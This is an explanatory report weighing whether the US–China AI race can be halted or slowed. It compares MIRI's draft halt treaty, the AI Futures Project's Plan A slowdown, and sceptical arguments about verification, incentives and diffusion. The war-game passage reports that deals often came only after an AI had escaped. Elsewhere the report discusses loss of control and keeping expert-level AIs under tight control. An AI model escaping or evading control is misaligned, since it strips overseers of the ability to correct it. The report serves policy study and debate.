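# Can the AI race be stopped? The beliefs that divide those who say yes from those who say no

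## What "stopping the race" means and what counts as a crux

The AI race is the competition among companies and states that speed up the development of artificial intelligence because they fear a rival will develop it first. The main competitors are American and Chinese developers, backed by their governments. The goal that worries people most is superintelligence, AI substantially better than the best humans at all thinking tasks. Some well-informed observers think the two governments could halt or slow the race by agreement, while others, looking at much the same facts, think nobody can. They disagree partly about the world and partly, without always noticing, about what "stop" and "can" mean.

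"Race" has no fixed meaning. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues each used their own definition. The editors point to an article that counts five races between the United States and China alone. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what a lead in AI would consist of: which capabilities, by how much, and for how long. The fear of a rival matters most for the question of stopping, because an agreement might remove that fear.

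### Who is racing, and with what

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI build most of the American frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. Google competes with them. On a Saturday in September 2026, the four biggest labs endorsed slower development, Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). When reporters asked President Trump about it the next day, he replied that "whoever wins with AI wins". A company can regret the race and still compete, because if it slows down alone, another company takes the lead. For this reason, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety (Stanciuc, 2026).

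The Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to train itself fully, and the chief AI scientist at Tencent, another Chinese developer, speaks openly of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI. Both examples come from *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a survey of Chinese views. The author's impression is that Chinese companies now take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence. If he is right, Chinese and American companies have different goals, and a promise to stop short of superintelligence would feel like a smaller sacrifice in China than in the United States. He also thinks such attitudes can change quickly.

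All these developers depend on compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI. Engineers count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, or in chips. For a training run the two measures connect through a simple product:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training

Computing power is often measured in Nvidia H100s, chips that each perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. A training run that uses 100,000 of them for 100 days at 40% of full speed takes about 3.5 × 10^26 operations. An inspector can reverse the calculation to work out how many chips a cheat would need, and for how long, to carry out a forbidden amount of training.

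Chips are physical, expensive and hard to make, so governments can control their supply. The Next Web reported in May 2026 that five large American technology companies had committed more than $650 billion to AI infrastructure for that year, with Nvidia as the central chip supplier and Huawei's Ascend chips as the Chinese alternative. The United States restricts exports to China of its best AI chips and of the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* reports that the United States has eased some of those limits, including the one on Nvidia's H200, and that China has suspended its export controls on rare earths until November 2026. Both governments already use their control of a physical input as a bargaining tool.

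Algorithmic progress is harder to stop. It means finding better methods, which let a developer reach the same ability with less compute. Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10^26 operations, and researchers then find methods four times as efficient. A run at the cap could now produce a model that would earlier have needed 4 × 10^26 operations, so the same cap would permit much more capable AI.

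People already disagree about how far algorithmic progress would undermine a limit on chips. *AI 2040*, from the nonprofit AI Futures Project, describes "Plan A", a US–China slowdown that would delay superintelligence to 2040. In the online discussion of it, one commenter predicted that researchers would probably discover and publish a method efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. Another thought this unlikely because he estimated, without giving a source, that about 90% of algorithmic progress itself depends on large amounts of compute. The higher the true share is, the more a limit on chips would also slow the discovery of better methods, and the longer it would delay superhuman AI.

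### Halt, slowdown, truce

"Stopping the race" can mean three things. The first is a halt, an enforced stop to building more capable AI with no fixed end date. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China cap the computation used to train AI, measured in FLOP, track AI chips to verify compliance, and restrict dangerous research. People could keep using existing AI. The halt would last until development could proceed without catastrophic risk, and nobody can predict when that will be.

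A slowdown is an enforced limit on the pace of progress, short of a halt. Plan A is a slowdown, and Amodei (2026) proposes another in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wants developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on risks can keep up, and adds that "progress will still seem fast". According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei's second essay on the subject includes a speed limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

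A slowdown might be hard to recognise from the outside. Even a freeze at today's capabilities would bring a transformation on the scale of the internet over 20 years, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of Plan A. Someone who expects a successful slowdown to look like stagnation will therefore be too quick to conclude that it has failed.

Rivals can also stop racing without stopping development, which this report calls a truce. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would enforce common standards, such as verifiable watermarks or distinct hardware, so that outsiders could tell military AI from civilian AI. The aim is to make the rivalry safer, and members could keep building more capable systems.

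*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The talks might lead to a slowdown, but the agreement shows only that the two rivals are willing to talk.

A truce between the US and China would slow AI only to the extent that each country's fear of the other is driving development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, puts more weight on money, describing a handful of companies racing for market share and investment. If Karpf is right, American labs would carry on much as before even after a truce. A halt or a slowdown would bind the companies whatever their motive, so either would be more effective than a truce but much harder to achieve.

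### Possible, politically possible, likely

The word "can" is as ambiguous as "stop". A stop is technically possible if governments that wanted one could carry it out, meaning they could measure compute, find the data centres and catch cheats. It is politically possible if some realistic course of events would lead both governments to want it and keep to it. It is likely if it has a better than even chance of happening. A likely stop must be politically possible, and a politically possible one must be technically possible, but the reverse is not true in either case.

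People who agree on every probability can still give opposite answers about whether the race can be stopped. Suppose two observers both see an 80% chance that the technical means would work, a 30% chance that the two governments would sign a deal if the means work, and a 50% chance that a signed deal would hold (the figures are invented). The chance of all three is 12%. One observer says the race can be stopped, thinking of the 80%, and the other says it can't, thinking of the 12%.

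Published arguments also shift between the senses. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judges global cooperation unlikely before a major incident. Karpf wrote two days later that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable". These statements are compatible, since Garekar's is about likelihood and Karpf's denies only that the outcome is fixed. The full title of the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) allows for both views, since it continues, "Don't count them out either."

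The editors of that collection credit Vaynman and Volpe's idea of a cartel with changing the problem from a technically intractable one to a politically challenging one. This is progress only to someone who thinks the political problem is easier to solve.

People who say the race "cannot" be stopped may also leave out who would be doing the stopping. Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues. A person can accept this and still believe that the two countries could stop together. Being unable to stop alone is the usual reason for wanting an agreement.

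Plan A shows how far apart the senses can be within a single position. The AI Futures Project calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction", though one "plausible enough to aim for". Its method, which Lawfare describes as "scenario scrutiny", tests whether a policy is possible by writing out in detail how it might work. The project is pessimistic about likelihood, putting the odds of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo says in Axios's *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* that it is still good to recommend the right thing to an audience that is "probably not going to listen".

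Now suppose a sceptic says there is a 10% chance of such a deal and concludes that the race cannot be stopped. Plan A gives the same forecast, so any disagreement between them is about whether a 10% chance is worth working for.

Axios reports that the authors think people can slow superintelligence but cannot prevent it. In the terms used here, a slowdown would be possible and a permanent halt impossible. The authors are less definite than that. They sketch a full halt as "Plan S", and one of them wrote in the online discussion that it is a serious proposal and might even be better than Plan A.

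People who say the race "cannot be stopped" often mean that it could have been stopped once, but that too many people now have the chips, the methods or money at stake.

### Cruxes

Once two people have agreed on their terms, some disagreement usually remains, and it is useful to find out what it rests on. A belief is a crux if changing your mind about it would change your mind about the question in dispute. The term comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning and teaches a method called double crux, in which two people who disagree look for a single belief that is a crux for both of them.

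CFAR's example is school uniforms. One person believes A, that middle school students should wear them, and the other disagrees. Together they look for a statement B on which they also disagree and which would decide the matter for each of them. B might be that uniforms smooth out class distinctions, because rich and poor pupils can no longer judge one another by their clothes. B is a double crux if the supporter would change their mind on learning that it is false, and the opponent on learning that it is true. They now agree on what would settle the matter, and B is closer than A to something a researcher could check. If B is still too vague, they look for a further statement, C, that would settle B.

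CFAR advises people to start by defining their claims with numbers and observable events, because many disagreements disappear at that step. Each person then lists their cruxes separately, and the two compare lists. When they find a possible shared crux, each imagines being wrong about it and asks honestly whether they would change their mind about the original question. Often they would not, which means they have not yet found what the disagreement depends on.

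The method's inventors acknowledge its limits. CFAR concedes that it has no dependable recipe for finding cruxes, and Sabien's *Double Crux*, a later version for CFAR's handbook, describes the technique as preliminary. The method also requires good faith, which is scarce in a public fight where each side gains by hiding its weak points.

Some people have no single crux. CFAR mentions someone with eight reasons for a belief, any five of which would be enough. Supporters and sceptics of a halt to the AI race differ in this respect. A lasting agreement needs several things to go right together, so a supporter who believes in such an agreement must believe in all of them and would change their mind if they lost any one, while a sceptic needs only one to fail. The belief that inspectors would catch a secret data centre large enough to matter is a crux for many supporters. But a sceptic who also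 thinks that Beijing would never sign could watch a flawless demonstration of inspection technology and remain just as sceptical.

### Facts and priors

Some cruxes are questions of fact that evidence could settle. Others depend on priors, the beliefs a person holds before looking at the evidence specific to the case.

Two friends disagree about whether a new restaurant opens on Mondays, a question of fact they can settle with a phone call. They also disagree about whether it will still be there in five years, though both have eaten there and seen the same half-full dining room. One is thinking of new restaurants in general, most of which she believes close early. The other is thinking of restaurants whose owners have already run a successful one. They can't settle this disagreement with a phone call because they have chosen different reference classes, the sets of past cases from which people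 estimate the odds for a new one.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, shows what evidence does in such a case:

new odds = prior odds × strength of the evidence

Suppose the pessimist gives the restaurant a 10% chance of lasting (odds of 1 to 9) and the optimist gives it 50% (1 to 1). Then it gets a glowing review, which is three times as likely for a restaurant that will last as for one that won't. The pessimist moves to odds of 3 to 9, or 25%, and the optimist to 3 to 1, or 75%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same review, but they are still far apart. Three more independent signs of equal strength would bring them to 90% and about 99%. Enough evidence therefore shrinks the disagreement caused by different priors. Agreements between great powers to give up a decisive technology are rare, so evidence about them accumulates slowly and people's conclusions still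 depend in large part on their priors.

Sabien names a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann among the ideas behind double crux. It states that if two ideal reasoners start from the same prior, and their resulting probabilities for a claim are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal. Real people are not ideal reasoners and seldom share all they know. Still, when two careful people have compared their evidence at length and continue to disagree, a difference in priors is a plausible cause.

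The first crux is how soon superintelligence will come, if at all, and whether that leaves long enough to negotiate. People also disagree about whether restraint serves each state's own interest or only its rival's, whether the two governments want a deal or merely say they do, and whether a government that had decided to stop could make its own companies and agencies obey. Another crux is whether either side could hide a serious project from the other, since an agreement may not survive if it could. People also differ on how fast AI know-how spreads beyond the few developers whom a deal would bind. The last crux is how quickly politics can change and how long agreements between rivals tend to last, and people's answers depend largely on which past cases they use for comparison.

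## The case that the race can be stopped

People who think governments can stop the race first point out that few organisations can take part in it. Few companies besides Nvidia and Huawei design AI chips, and only a few manufacturers can make them, such as TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A's text, notes in *Introducing Plan A* on his blog Astral Codex Ten that all these firms are in the United States, China or states that depend closely on one of them. If Washington and Beijing acted together, they could tell almost the whole industry whom to supply.

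The hardware is also hard to hide. Developers train frontier models in data centres the size of small cities, and some of these centres use a whole power plant's output. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, estimates in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that about 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress is in large data centres. If he is right, governments could leave laptops and small firms alone.

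The next premise is that every government has something to fear from the race, even the one that wins it. Developers might lose control of their AI, whoever commands a superintelligence might become a dictator, and a rival that expects to be overpowered might start a war first. Kokotajlo argues that a leader who takes only one of these dangers seriously still has a reason to want a deal.

Supporters conclude from this that leaders who understood the danger would agree to stop. Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, make this case in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They say that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt, but that both would be willing if their leaders understood the risk.

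Most of the argument depends on that "if". A leader can fully understand the danger and still race, because he trusts his own side to handle it better than the other. Kokotajlo concedes much of this. He calls the American president and the heads of the AI companies the hardest people to persuade, since they might end up in control of the superintelligence. He also guesses that the United States is less likely than China to want a deal, because the country in front tends to think things are going fine.

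His main evidence that leaders might change their minds comes from about 100 war games his team has run, most of them starting a few months before AI automates AI research. In a fair number, though not most, the players representing the United States and China agreed to shut down their data centres. They usually agreed too late, after an AI had escaped. In three or four games, one or both countries kept a small secret project going after the agreement. The games suggest that a shutdown comes naturally to frightened people who have just watched the danger unfold. They are weaker evidence of how real heads of government would act, since those leaders have more to lose and may never get so clear a warning.

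### The halt: MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and his co-authors have drafted a full treaty for a halt. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement and could later admit other powers. The council would stay small so that it could change the rules quickly, but the agreement would include as many countries as possible. They argue that a deal binding only the two leaders would fail because the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The coalition would offer reluctant states security and access to AI infrastructure, and impose sanctions if that didn't work. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could take stronger action to disrupt the project.

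The central prohibition is on training any model with more than 10^24 operations. Anyone using between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and would be monitored. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the limit. People could keep using it, but nobody could train another model on that scale.

Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility either. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 40% of full speed, they would need 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and about five years to perform 10^24. A small group could therefore complete a run that required approval without getting it, but would need years to complete one large enough to be banned outright.

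The most contentious prohibition is on research. The authors call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but see no way around it here, because algorithmic progress keeps reducing the computation needed for a given ability. They cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year. After five years at that rate, a training run at the 10^24 limit would match one of about 2.4 × 10^26 today. The coalition would therefore ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier to hide, while allowing work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars. The authors estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned work, so governments could realistically monitor them.

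The halt might last for decades. Conditions for ending it could include years of success in alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals people intend, and an established consensus that the field's methods would work on a superintelligence.

The paper acknowledges that under such an agreement the world would give up some benefits of AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might leak secrets. It also says that the political will for the agreement does not exist. It therefore proposes starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the full restrictions later, as states have often done in arms control.

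The staged start is in some tension with the rest of their case. They argue that governments must act before anyone trains a dangerous system, and that more chips spread to more places the longer governments delay. They think their terms would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted them when the draft appeared in November 2025, but that advances in AI could make those terms less effective. A staged start is easier to negotiate, but it takes time, and by their account there may be little left.

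### The slowdown: Plan A and its rivals

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened. AI dominates the 2028 US presidential election, and the new president has to choose a policy in 2029. According to *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, the project had already been using the letters A to D internally to sort strategies. Kokotajlo went through the current list of five strategies with Lawfare in August 2026.

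| Plan | Deal with China? | What the United States does |
|---|---|---|
| D, the default | No | Lets its companies race as fast as they can |
| C, "burn the lead" | No | Slows down by a few months at most, so as to stay ahead of China |
| B, "fight China" | No | Slows down a little and also holds China back, through strict export controls, sabotage or even military strikes |
| A, the verified slowdown | Yes | Develops AI cautiously, with China and others able to check, and delays superintelligence to about 2040 |
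| S, "shut it all down" | Yes | Halts AI development |

A president could also try to negotiate first and keep B, C or D in reserve. In each of the project's short scenarios for these three, the talks fail because the United States will not let China verify American compliance. Supporters of a deal therefore have to persuade Washington, as well as Beijing, to open its data centres to the other side.

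Plan A has four principles. Governments would buy time by forbidding an intelligence explosion, the very fast progress that might follow once AI systems do the AI research. They would require total research transparency, so developers would publish what happens in the data centres where they train models, but keep customers' conversations and the models' trained parameters private. They would spread AI widely, so that several companies in several countries reach the frontier together. And they would make the build-up of computing power reversible, so that if the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the data centres the other had built since signing it.

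The last principle concerns the data centres that the world would keep building under Plan A. Kokotajlo's rough guess is that ten times as much compute makes AI research about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it about ten times as fast. If the deal broke down after compute had grown a hundredfold, a race that would have taken a year might take about five weeks. To prevent this, each country could give its rival a kill switch for every new chip, or build its new data centres in a third country, where the rival could seize or wreck them without attacking either side's homeland. The project calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

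Under Plan A, each government would regulate its own companies, with no global regulator. Each would see what the others were doing and, if alarmed, complain, bargain or threaten. Other countries would have a say from the start, and most of the major ones would join within a year or two. Kokotajlo compares the arrangement to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, in which officials who did not trust each other stayed in constant contact about who would do what. He expects hundreds of people on each side to talk every day.

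Development would stop completely only twice. The first stop would last about six months in 2029, while the parties set up inspections. The second would come later in the 2030s, when AI matched the best human experts. Developers would then use very large numbers of these AIs to work on alignment.

Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments carry out Plan A. He thinks total research transparency is probably the part of the plan least likely to happen. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* calls the project "overly optimistic, but not crazy" and says the plan would hold up even if AI had a much less dramatic effect on the economy than the scenario assumes.

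### Where the two camps part

The slowdown camp's main objection to a halt is that it would collapse before achieving anything. Alexander thinks an agreement should give its parties what they want within a decade or two, because great-power agreements often don't last much longer.

Their other objection to a halt is that a country could cheat by running a secret AI project. The AI Futures Project estimates that about 1.5% of existing chips might escape the count, and that a country using all of its hidden chips in secret would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The open projects can stay ahead of the secret one during a slowdown because they keep advancing, but during a halt it eventually passes them. The objection is therefore strong against a thirty-year halt but very weak against a five-year one.

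The two camps also disagree about who will solve alignment. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could do it in ten years, and he puts his hope in very large numbers of expert-level AIs, kept under tight control. Scher and colleagues would halt development before anyone built AI capable of automating AI research, which would rule out using those AIs. They reply that early versions might not be capable enough to solve the problem or trustworthy enough to help, and that nobody can reliably predict at what point a model becomes dangerous. This disagreement seems to be a crux, because anyone convinced that developers could safely control expert-level AI would have much less reason to insist on a halt, and without that belief there is little reason to prefer Plan A.

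Supporters of a halt also object that Plan A lets computing power build up for years. The researcher Tom Davidson has compared the result to dry tinder, because AI could advance very fast if the deal broke down. The project's answer is mutually assured compute destruction, but that would work only if governments were willing to use it in a crisis. In the online discussion of Plan A, some readers wanted to limit compute instead. One suggested destroying many of the existing chips, along with the factories and machines that make them. Another would restrict the supply of chips but let research on methods continue, which he thought might provide an extra 15 to 30 years in many cases.

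MIRI also considered removing the chips. It estimates that a country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give the others plenty of time to respond. It decided to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI. Kokotajlo worries that if the industry were dismantled, a secret project with 100,000 chips might gain a decisive advantage because the rest of the world had given up its chips. The same project would gain little under Plan A.

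The two camps' proposals differ less than their slogans suggest. MIRI's halt would end once its governing body was satisfied that development was safe, and Plan A's second pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. One supporter of a halt therefore sees little difference between the two until governments control the race and have to decide how to use that control. Both proposals would first require governments to find the chips, let rivals inspect them and forbid the most dangerous training. If governments took those steps for Plan A and then became more frightened, they could turn the slowdown into a halt without starting again.

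The two plans would require very different sacrifices, however. Under Plan A, companies would keep selling better products and governments would enjoy rapid growth, while under the MIRI draft nobody could train even a successor to DeepSeek-R1. Kokotajlo currently guesses that Plan A is easier to achieve and more stable. He would consider supporting a halt instead if he became convinced that governments could maintain a deal for decades. He adds that nobody really knows what will be politically feasible, and that people in Washington are good at judging what is feasible now but poor at predicting what will be feasible in a few years.

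### Could the company heads stop by themselves?

Some supporters find the focus on governments puzzling, because several of the people leading the race say it frightens them. Scher and colleagues collected examples. Sam Altman, who now heads OpenAI, wrote in 2015 that superintelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10–25%. Elon Musk of xAI has indicated that he takes part because others would build it without him. These supporters argue that if these men and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all wanted to stop, they could meet, agree on terms and use their influence to bring in the Chinese leadership.

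One reply is that the heads of AI companies have less power than they seem to. Investors gave them money and position because they expected progress, and might take both away if progress stopped. Company heads also distrust one another. One who is sure that a rival would build a dangerous superintelligence has a reason to build one first, even if he thinks his own version is risky.

Events in 2026 give the argument some support. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, the Institute for Progress reports. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that OpenAI and Anthropic had in effect endorsed the letter, which he found very encouraging because the companies had until recently been following something close to Plan D. In September the four biggest labs went further and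 supported slower development. But the letter asked the government to act, and Amodei wants an antitrust waiver before competitors coordinate. So far the companies have shown that they might accept a common limit, but they haven't shown that they could impose one on themselves. A pact among them would also leave out China's developers.

### Regulating at home first

In Plan A's scenario, the United States adopts almost no important AI regulation until the deal with China. Kokotajlo now regrets this. After criticism from the AI researcher Richard Ngo and others, he thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Many Americans already want strict rules, whatever China does. He also expects Beijing to take an American proposal more seriously if Washington has already accepted limits on its own companies, and thinks an early start would help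 if AI advances faster than the scenario assumes.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) describes four ways to slow AI development in the US. The government could order a temporary pause, during which companies used all their computing power to serve customers. It could reserve, say, 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. It could bar companies from using models less than nine months old to help with AI research. Or it could set a legal limit on the risk each company creates, as estimated by independent assessors. The project considers this last option the best if governments could run it well.

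By a rough calculation, reserving compute might slow research to a little less than half its current speed. Kokotajlo thinks companies now spend perhaps half their compute on research and training. The project assumes that published safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so the rule would cut the effective share from about 50% to 10%. The estimate of research speed then follows from Kokotajlo's rule of thumb for compute and speed.

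The obvious objection is that China would overtake the United States if it stopped. *America First* argues that only the United States can build frontier models at present, and asks whether it could slow progress alone. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted. Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models through published methods, theft and distillation (training a model on another model's answers), so they would slow down too if there were fewer new American models. Scher and colleagues think an American pause might gain only about six months.

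Even on the project's figures, the United States could gain at most a year or so by acting alone, whereas an international agreement might gain years or decades. Domestic regulation is therefore mainly a way to reach an agreement, but it could also make one harder to reach. Kokotajlo expects China to want a deal once its leaders realise that they cannot catch up, but an American slowdown would narrow the gap and give them some reason to think they can. He accepts that a slowdown would help China a little, and proposes that the United States open talks at the same time, tell Beijing that the slowdown is already helping it, and ask for a matching plan within four weeks.

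## The case that the race cannot be stopped

In January 2026, eight months before he called for slower development, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast. If all the companies in democratic countries held back, authoritarian countries would keep going. He could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop, because the technology has enormous economic and military value and nobody has a meaningful way to enforce a promise.

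People who agree with the January essay rely on four arguments: whoever pauses gives the lead to a rival, no deal would suit both governments, nobody can take back knowledge that has spread, and too much money depends on progress. Refuting one argument doesn't refute the others, but not all of them are enough on their own. The first, for example, is only an argument against one country stopping alone.

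### Whoever pauses loses the lead

American officials usually begin with what the winner would gain. According to President Trump's AI Action Plan, the country with the biggest AI industry will write the world's rules for the technology and "reap broad economic and military benefits". The consultancy American Global Strategies (2026) quotes the line with approval. In the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026), the cybersecurity expert Dmitri Alperovitch predicts that whoever has the best models and infrastructure will probably win the 21st century. House Speaker Mike Johnson wants some guardrails but says that losing the edge over China "would be a national security threat". Trump believes winning would itself help deal with the risks, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

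James Pethokoukis (2026), of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, imagines that in late 2022 a Chinese company, perhaps Alibaba or the mysterious start-up DeepSeek, has just unveiled a powerful language model, and American efforts are a year or two behind. In this scenario, he writes, the United States got social media and Communist China gets "humanity's last invention".

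The danger of falling behind depends on how much of an advantage a lead in AI would give. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes three ideas that became popular in American policy circles after the release of ChatGPT: human-level AI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. Amodei makes a claim close to the third in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), where he writes that a country three years behind in AI could resemble medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. If AI arrived gradually, a country that had fallen behind would have time to notice and respond, so it would risk less by slowing down.

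The rivalry argument is convincing against one country stopping alone. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* (2026) uses it against a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would outlaw new AI computing capacity in the United States, and concludes that "unilateral disarmament does not work". The argument applies to two countries stopping together only if one of them would cheat and get away with it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) supports this worry by arguing that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever carries on while others pause could inherit the lead. Good enough inspections would make the rivalry argument much weaker against an agreement.

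### A shared danger is not yet a deal

Pethokoukis imagines an America in roughly the position China has been in since 2022. If Americans would refuse to freeze the race in that position, Chinese leaders have the same reason to refuse, and better inspections would not change their minds.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (July 2026), the newsletter writer Dave Friedman argues that Plan A confuses a shared interest with a bargain that both sides have reason to keep. He grants that both governments could fear losing control of AI, but says they could still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sees frontier research, who sets the danger thresholds, who inspects sites linked to the military, and who gets the gains afterwards.

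Plan A offers China access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. Friedman thinks the terms most attractive to Beijing are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. If the terms instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see the deal as containment rather than arms control. Inspectors can check whether a country is complying, but they can't give it a reason to keep complying as technology, leaders and the balance of power change. Friedman notes that the AI Futures Project's own analysis puts the chance of the agreement collapsing or running into serious trouble within ten years at roughly 48%.

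Friedman also rejects the hope that leaders will agree once they understand the danger. Chinese leaders might understand it fully and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to a stronger international project that exposes their research, limits their armed forces and weakens the Party. He expects Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which all have some control over the chip supply, to bargain for exemptions and security guarantees. He thinks Plan A's deliberately vulnerable data centres might tempt a government to strike first in a crisis, and he doubts that either state is able to carry out its side of the plan.

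Some Chinese commentary fits his prediction. Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) reports that in September Chinese experts described both the American calls to slow down and the calls to press on as ways of containing China. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and was relaying the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, so both have an interest in this reading. But the reading has some basis in Amodei's June essay, which proposes that democracies deny chips to their adversaries and put themselves in the strongest position to "contain and outcompete" repressive regimes.

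The commentator Yishan thinks that China might accept equality with America in AI but would never sign a deal that locked in American superiority. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* concedes that if he is right, there is probably no deal that both sides would accept now. But it replies that peace treaties often contain concessions that looked impossible until the day of signing, and that very powerful AI would give both sides much to gain from an agreement.

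Friedman does not rule out cooperation. He would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that each side could reverse, and he treats something like Plan A as a distant endpoint. He therefore objects to a grand bargain in the next few years. His argument counts against every kind of stop only if superintelligence will arrive before governments can finish this gradual process.

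### Knowledge that has already spread

Even a deal that suited both governments might come too late. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* (Australian Institute of International Affairs, 2026), Muhammad Amir, a doctoral researcher in international relations, argues that nobody can uninvent knowledge once it has spread. He challenges a fairly modest proposal, under which the few developers able to build the most capable systems would slow down together, under inspection, once AI crossed agreed danger thresholds.

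Amir thinks nuclear arms control is a good model for writing AI rules but a poor one for enforcing them. States could borrow its red lines, declared thresholds and crisis channels. But a nuclear weapons programme needs rare materials and visible facilities, and inspectors can examine its centrifuges. AI needs data, algorithms, computing power and talent, which are spread across the world economy.

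He writes that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was producing 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone within a year of Washington tightening its controls on advanced chips. He also cites the US Commerce Department's order of June 2026, which made Anthropic withdraw its best models temporarily. Anthropic replied that the flaw that worried the government could already be reproduced in rival systems. The Washington Free Beacon adds that Chinese hackers have already used an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, to attack Taiwanese government websites.

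The hacking shows that nobody can take back a model once it is public. But supporters of a halt want to prevent more capable models, which doesn't require recalling the old ones. In the chip example, a country got around limits imposed by its rival, which is weak evidence about whether it would evade limits it had agreed to. Anthropic's closest rivals are among the few developers that an agreement would bind. To rule out a halt, Amir would also need to show that future methods will spread as easily as current ones and work without enormous numbers of chips.

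His argument is also hard to reconcile with the rivalry argument. If followers can copy a breakthrough within months, the winner of the race gains only a brief advantage, and a country gives up little by slowing down. If followers can't catch up, a deal among the leaders would cover most of the danger. A sceptic can hold both arguments by adding that a lead of a few months would be enough to win permanently, but that claim needs its own defence.

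Amir still wants governments to require that a human authorise any use of lethal force, and to set up direct lines between the major powers for crises that involve automated systems. He argues that each state would benefit from these measures whatever its rivals did, so they require much less trust than a pause.

### The money already committed

In his January essay, Amodei calls the economics of AI a trap. AI could bring in trillions of dollars a year, and he says American policymakers have largely rejected even chip export controls and modest regulation. Data centres already produce a substantial share of US economic growth, which ties the government's political interests to the companies' financial ones. He imagines AI and chip companies with revenues of about $3 trillion a year and a combined value of about $30 trillion, and a few people with fortunes in the trillions.

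Companies have already committed much of the money for AI development, including $650 billion that five of them set aside for AI infrastructure in 2026. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), Gordon Goldstein writes that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown by more than 300% a year since 2022. Each new data centre adds lenders, shareholders and builders who would lose money if development stopped.

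Even a company that favours a pause feels this pressure. Anthropic called in June for the world to have the option of slowing down. Fortune (2026) reported that it had filed confidential papers for a share listing only the week before, and that its valuation had reached $965 billion. Some observers suspected that the warning was meant to stir up interest in the shares. Lawfare pointed out that the company was offering to halt development of its most lucrative products if its competitors verifiably did the same. Even if the warning was sincere, shareholders who had paid for growth would have good reason to resist such a halt.

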